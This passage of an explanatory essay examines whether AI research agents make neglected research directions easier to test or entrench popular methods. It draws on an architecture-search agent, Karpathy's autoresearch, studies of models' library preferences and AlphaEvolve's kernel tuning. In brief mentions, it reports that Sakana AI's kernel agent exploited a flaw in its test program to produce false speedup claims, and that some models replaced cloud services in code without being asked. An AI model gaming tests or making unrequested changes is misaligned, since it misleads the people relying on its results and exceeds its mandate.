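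Mabrok proposes AI systems for this second kind of decision. They include systems that match abandoned methods to open problems, restate known results in a different mathematical language, or challenge the assumptions behind a research proposal. Researchers could also use a citation judge to find ideas that it ranks low mainly because they lack tools or followers. Most ideas with few followers are probably unpopular for good reasons, so this search would only suggest which ones to test.

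## Research agents, the directions they repeat and the ones they make cheaper

A research agent is an AI system that proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the result, usually many times in a row. Agents could make neglected directions easier to test, but they could also end up only testing small variations of whatever already works.

### One agent, a hundred experiments

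Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe an agent that worked for about ten weeks at University College Dublin to design an unusual kind of image recognition network. Image recognition networks represent an image as a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records where a feature occurs. Vision transformers normally apply attention to positions in the image, but the agent's network was allowed to apply it only to channels. Language models are trained on much less text about attention over channels, so the agent could not simply follow a standard design.

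The agent was a general-purpose language model with access to a computing cluster. It changed one thing at a time, trained the network and compared the result with the best version so far, called the champion. It added the change to the champion if accuracy rose and reverted it otherwise. About 100 experiments took roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin wrote the brief and revised it several times, but the agent chose the experiments.

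On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first experiment, which added a standard transformer component to each block, produced about 80% of that gain. From the 14th experiment to the 42nd, only six of the 29 changes raised accuracy, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

The agent never built on a version it had discarded, even when it was stuck. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several rounds, although its instructions allowed another bold attempt. On ImageNet, it gained 0.26 points by adapting a published form of attention that needs less computation, then tried five variations, all of which failed. During this period it wrote "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but its next proposal was another variation. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a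 few familiar, well-cited papers, although nobody had trained it to predict citations.

Many of the agent's decisions also depended largely on chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a gain of 0.01 points is a single image. The agent kept one change that gained 0.01 points and discarded another that gained the same. Of the 23 changes it kept on CIFAR-10, six gained 0.05 points or less. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment with a new random start, so some of these gains were probably luck, and some of the rejected ideas may have been good. The agent later retried a few rejected ideas, but it gave most of them only one run.

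Some settings that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowered it when the agent moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and to a network with nearly four times as many weights. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million weights | CIFAR-100, 22 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training on blends of images | Removing it gained 0.68 | Adding it gained 0.77 |
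| Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers | Removing it gained 0.13 | Adding it gained 0.30 |
| Randomly skipping layers during training | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

The agent had carried the old settings over without checking them and started retesting them only after a human told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin note that the network's training and evaluation also differed between the phases, which may explain part of the reversal.

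### Workflow or model?

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the workflow, which kept every improvement and reverted everything else. This is a form of hill climbing, in which a search moves only to a better neighbouring point. Because the workflow kept only one best design at a time, the agent could not develop a second design in parallel or combine two changes that each failed on their own.

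Suppose the champion scores 80. A new kind of layer scores 78 at the current learning rate, and the old layer scores 79 at a lower rate, but the new layer would score 84 at the lower rate. An agent that changes one thing at a time will reject both changes and never test them together. The rule therefore disadvantages unusual ideas in the same way as the tests by Narang and colleagues, who trained every transformer modification with nearly the settings that suited the ordinary transformer.

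The best evidence for blaming the workflow comes from partway through the CIFAR-10 experiments, when Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to research papers, permitted more changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed the network's code, not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The model was the same before and after, but because the three changes were made at once, it is unclear which mattered most.

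They attribute the retreat after bold attempts failed and the preference for familiar papers to the model itself, since no instruction called for either. They present this division as a judgement to be tested, and it rests on one run of one agent on one problem. A person might have been just as cautious, but no human researcher worked on the same task with the same budget.

Encouragingly, the agent in this run could also depart from convention when an experiment showed that it should, at least when the unconventional option was as easy to test as the standard one. Ordinary transformers split attention into several parallel "heads". The agent tried this with channels twice, got worse results both times, and kept a single head.

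### What a five-minute score rewards

The choice of score can favour established methods even if the agent has no preference for them. This is easy to see in *autoresearch*, a small set-up for automated experiments published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026). An agent edits one file containing a complete language model and its training procedure. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU, and the agent keeps the change if the score improves. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

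The time limit makes the score depend partly on how well a design suits the hardware, because a model with slow operations completes fewer training steps. Suppose the ordinary model completes 1,000 steps in five minutes. A model with a new layer learns as much in 800 steps, but without a fast kernel it completes only 600, so the agent reverts the change. The agent would have kept the same layer if a faster kernel had allowed 850 steps.

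Karpathy writes in his documentation that the search will find the best model for the user's own platform within the time budget, and that the results are not comparable with those from other platforms. For example, the default model uses banded attention, which in some layers lets each word draw only on nearby words. He warns that this pattern may be very inefficient on smaller computers and recommends full attention there. An agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about banded attention on a data-centre GPU and on a laptop.

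This kind of search suits someone who wants a good model for their own machine. Karpathy also leaves start-up and compilation out of the five minutes, so an operation isn't penalized for taking a long time to compile. But the log of an overnight search contains dozens of rejected ideas, which a reader could easily assume were bad. If developers trained a research judgement model on many such logs, it would learn which ideas suit current chips and kernels. Recording the number of training steps and operations alongside the score would show which ideas were rejected only because they ran slowly.

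### Popular languages and libraries

Agents may also strengthen established methods through the software they choose. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. The models used NumPy, the usual library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which encouraged overuse, but their preferences were similar with other prompts. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

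Twist and colleagues then asked models to write the initial code for five projects where speed or memory control mattered, such as a trading platform. The models chose Python most often, 58% of the time, and never chose Rust, a fast language designed for such work. Their written recommendations were a poor guide to what they used. An agent asked which tool is best may therefore recommend one it would not use itself.

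When Twist and colleagues asked eight models for a deep learning project, six used TensorFlow in at least 75% of their responses, although most researchers had moved to PyTorch by then. Old code stays on the internet for years, so a model may favour whatever was popular when people wrote most of its training data. Past investment in a tool would then keep influencing new projects even after researchers had moved on.

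Models are also better at writing code in popular languages. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of the puzzles in Python at the first attempt, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two languages with far fewer users. For most of the models, failures in the rare languages were mainly programs that did not compile.

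Gu and colleagues also had coding agents build complete applications, with no help except error messages. The agents typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools, but often five to ten with niche ones. If developers respond by moving to mainstream tools, the next models will have more mainstream code to train on.

Popularity does not fully explain these results. DeepSeek-V3 solved more puzzles in Rust (71%) than in the more widely used C (68%). Another model solved none of the 3,011 puzzles in Erlang, which suggests that the test set-up was partly at fault. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what AI adds from advantages that popular languages already had. The models in both studies are also well behind today's best, and a model given a single attempt at a puzzle can't read an error message and correct its code.

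*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that a model can be better at using one library than another with similar functions, and that models differ in how well they use the same library. If competition keeps several models in use, a field may therefore favour several libraries instead of one.

Data from real projects are less worrying than the laboratory tests. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that five coding agents submitted to well-regarded projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. But only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project did not already depend on, so human developers had probably already chosen most of these libraries.

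An agent that keeps to a project's existing tools will help an unusual project as well as a conventional one, but it is unlikely to lead a conventional project in a new direction. Agents do not always keep to the existing tools. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a finding that models sometimes replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

These habits could have a large effect because so many people use agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. But preferring a library doesn't amount to preferring a research direction, because an agent can use NumPy and PyTorch to test almost any idea, provided the idea can be written as operations that these libraries run fast.

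### Agents that tune the fast path

Agents also write the kernels that determine which operations run fast. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, starts with a human-supplied program and evaluator. A language model proposes changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions become the starting points for further changes.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It had also made one version of the FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, and had shortened kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, and the company's designers checked the change for use in an upcoming chip. Google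 DeepMind (2026) added that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

These are the companies' own figures, but they fit the loop in which chips and attention shape each other. An agent that runs on transformers has made transformers faster to train and has changed the chips that will train the next ones. The published gains for Gemini are small so far. The 1% figure implies that the improved kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of that kernel could have saved more than that.

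Contests for kernel-writing agents can steer the agents' makers towards established methods. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an entry in one such contest, run on NVIDIA's B200 chips. It credits the contest and its tasks to the team behind FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running large language models.

### Kernels for operations that nobody has tuned

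The same kind of agent could do more for a neglected operation, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. AlphaEvolve sped up attention, which experts had tuned for years, by at most 32.5%, while Nair and Jiang made one part of a capsule network more than six times as fast just by fusing two steps. Neither project directly tested whether agents gain more on neglected operations.

Research on kernel-writing models is recent. KernelBench, a benchmark from early 2025, tests whether a model can write a faster kernel for a given PyTorch program. A kernel counts only if its output matches PyTorch's and it reaches a set speed. When KernelBench appeared, the best models wrote correct kernels that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than a fifth of the tasks. *CompoundingKernel* cites several later agents, including CudaForge, which uses hardware feedback to improve its kernels.

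Agents could also make it easier to change chips. In the tests by Mince and colleagues, the most common reason a function failed on a GPU or TPU was that nobody had written the necessary kernel. The benchmark *JAXBench* (2026) now tests agents on writing fast TPU kernels. AlphaEvolve has also tuned work that the TPU's designers did not have in mind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, which has little in common with training a neural network.

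The main risk is that a fast kernel may give wrong results. In February 2025 Sakana AI had to correct its claims of large speedups after users found that its agent had exploited a flaw in the test program. A researcher can check a kernel for a standard operation against a trusted library, but for a new operation someone has to write a slow, simple version first and compare the two on many inputs, including unusual sizes. The backward pass, which training needs, requires the same check.

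Agents can at best supply the missing software, so an operation that suits the chip badly will stay slow even with a well-optimized kernel.

### Cheap labour for fair comparisons

Comparing methods at equal effort takes many runs and a lot of people's time. Agents can now do much of this work. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the computing for the Dublin study would have cost about $7,200. The researchers also spent one or two hours supervising the agent on each day it was active. If it had been active every day of the ten weeks, that would total 70 to 140 hours, far less than a doctoral student would need to run 100 experiments by hand.

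At Karpathy's scale, the comparison takes even less compute. A single GPU could run 100 five-minute experiments on each of two rival designs in under 17 hours.

Giving an agent equal time on each method may still favour the popular one, because the agent has learned from thousands of papers and programs about it and perhaps a dozen about the other. That knowledge is another form of past investment in the popular method. A fairer trial might give the agent good documentation on the neglected method and let it practise first, or allow that method more time and report the results at several time limits.

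### Which effect is larger?

Whether agents weaken or strengthen lock-in depends partly on how one measures the work of testing an idea. The invented figures below give the hours of human work needed to test a standard idea and an unusual one.

| | Standard idea | Unusual idea | Standard tests given up for one unusual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 10 hours | 200 hours | 20 |
| Agent that helps more with unusual ideas | 2 hours | 20 hours | 10 |
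| Agent that helps more with standard ideas | 1 hour | 50 hours | 50 |

A student with 60 hours to spare can test the unusual idea with either kind of agent but not without one, so any agent weakens lock-in for this student. A laboratory that wants as many publishable results as possible will look at the last column instead. With the second agent, one unusual test takes as long as 50 standard ones, compared with 20 before, so the laboratory has less reason than ever to test unusual ideas.

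The kernel results suggest that agents could help more with software for unusual operations, since software for popular ones has less room to improve. For the rest of the work, the programming studies suggest that agents help more with common approaches, though these studies tested older models. Saving 1% of Gemini's training time is also worth more to Google financially than making one student's new layer ten times as fast, so companies will probably run most kernel agents on the operations they already use.

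On present evidence, research agents seem likely to make unusual ideas easier to try than before, but to choose standard ones by default. If so, how often agents pursue unusual ideas will depend largely on whether people ask for them.

An experimenter could measure how agents change the resources a research direction requires by having the same agents implement pairs of operations, one with a tuned library kernel and one without. For each operation, the experimenter would record the human hours and computing used and the share of the chip's peak speed reached. If the gaps between the paired operations shrank with each new generation of agents, the agents would be weakening the lock-in that tuned kernels create.

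Measuring choices requires a different test, and *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, offers a useful model. Agents in the study will have to use an external library but will not be told which one. Their choices will count as concentrated if, at most of the decision points, they choose one library more than half the time and that library is the most common choice across two agents and two programming languages. The plan does not assume an even split, because some libraries are better for the task.

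An experiment could give research agents an open problem and record which family of methods each one proposes. Human researchers would need to get the same problem for comparison, since people also crowd into popular directions. If the agents mostly proposed the same methods, that would be worrying only if they did so more than the humans, or if every laboratory used the same agent.

### Alignment problems with and without a score

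Because agents need a score, they may help more with some problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) than with others. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that an agent swarm can research any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". In the same article, an analyst says the method requires a file the agent may change, a fixed time for each experiment and a single metric that the agent can test objectively.

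Some alignment problems fit this description. If a model helps with dangerous requests when users phrase them a certain way, researchers can count how often it still does so after each change to its training. The August 2026 paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, is about using automated research to reduce alignment failures.

Other problems have no agreed score. Researchers may want to know whether a test of honesty measures honesty, or whether a model has a harmful tendency that nobody has thought to look for. In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, for example, an agent could have run thousands of tests on labelled concepts without making much progress on discovering new ones.

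In Karpathy's set-up, a person chooses the score and the agent cannot work without one, so its use on scored problems is not evidence that agents prefer them. The greater risk may be that funders and laboratories see rapid progress on scored problems and move staff and computing towards them. Agents could also help with unscored problems, for example by searching for new kinds of failure or designing better tests, but people would have to judge much of that work themselves.

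Faster substitutes for the real score can also mislead. Karpathy suggests training a smaller network when the full test takes too long, but three of the Dublin agent's settings that helped a small network harmed a larger one. An alignment method that works on a small model could likewise fail on a larger one, and some failures may not appear in the small model at all.

### Bold experiments, parallel branches and repeated tests

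Safdar and Saadeldin propose several changes to the workflow. They would reserve every *k*th experiment for a mechanism the agent had not tried, even if it seemed unlikely to succeed. The agent would develop a few champions in parallel, each with a different design philosophy. Some experiments would start from a discarded version or combine two ideas that had failed separately. Each accepted finding would be labeled with the scale and data on which it had worked, and the agent would retest the most important findings whenever those conditions changed. Safdar and Saadeldin present these proposals as hypotheses because they did not compare the revised workflow with the old one.

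Reserving some experiments for bold ideas seems to sacrifice little once progress has slowed. The agent's successful changes added about one percentage point in total during the 29 experiments in which it was stuck. Reserving a fifth of those experiments would have reduced that gain by about 0.2 points on average.

The last part of the run, on ImageNet, came closest to testing this remedy. Safdar and Saadeldin required bold structural ideas, made the agent assess how new each proposal was and listed five possible directions. The agent tried versions of all five, but only two of its 18 experiments improved the network. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the dataset and the training method changed at the same time and each bold idea had to beat a well-tuned champion almost at once. The bandit results suggest that a reserved experiment will probably work better as the start of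 a branch than as a single run.

Parallel branches are already common in automated search. AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into "islands", groups that develop mostly separately, and can keep programs that differ in features such as length or complexity even if they don't have the highest scores. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system with islands that, with equal budgets, beat two other open systems on six of nine problems. The comparison was between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the islands contributed. An archive of varied programs could also cover only one research direction, for example if it contained only attention kernels of different lengths.

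Retesting has the most direct support. When Safdar and Saadeldin told the agent to retune its settings for CIFAR-100, restoring label smoothing gained 0.30 points and restoring blended images gained 0.77. The agent found these gains only by repeating tests whose outcome it already seemed to know. This evidence also comes from a single run, with no comparison agent that kept the old settings.

Experimenters could run a controlled comparison of four workflows in Karpathy's set-up: the usual keep-or-revert rule and one version with each of the three remedies. Running each workflow five times, with 100 five-minute experiments per run and a change of dataset halfway through, would take only about a week of training on a single GPU. Such short experiments would reveal little about directions that need months of work, but they could show whether any of the remedies leads an agent to results it would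 otherwise have missed.
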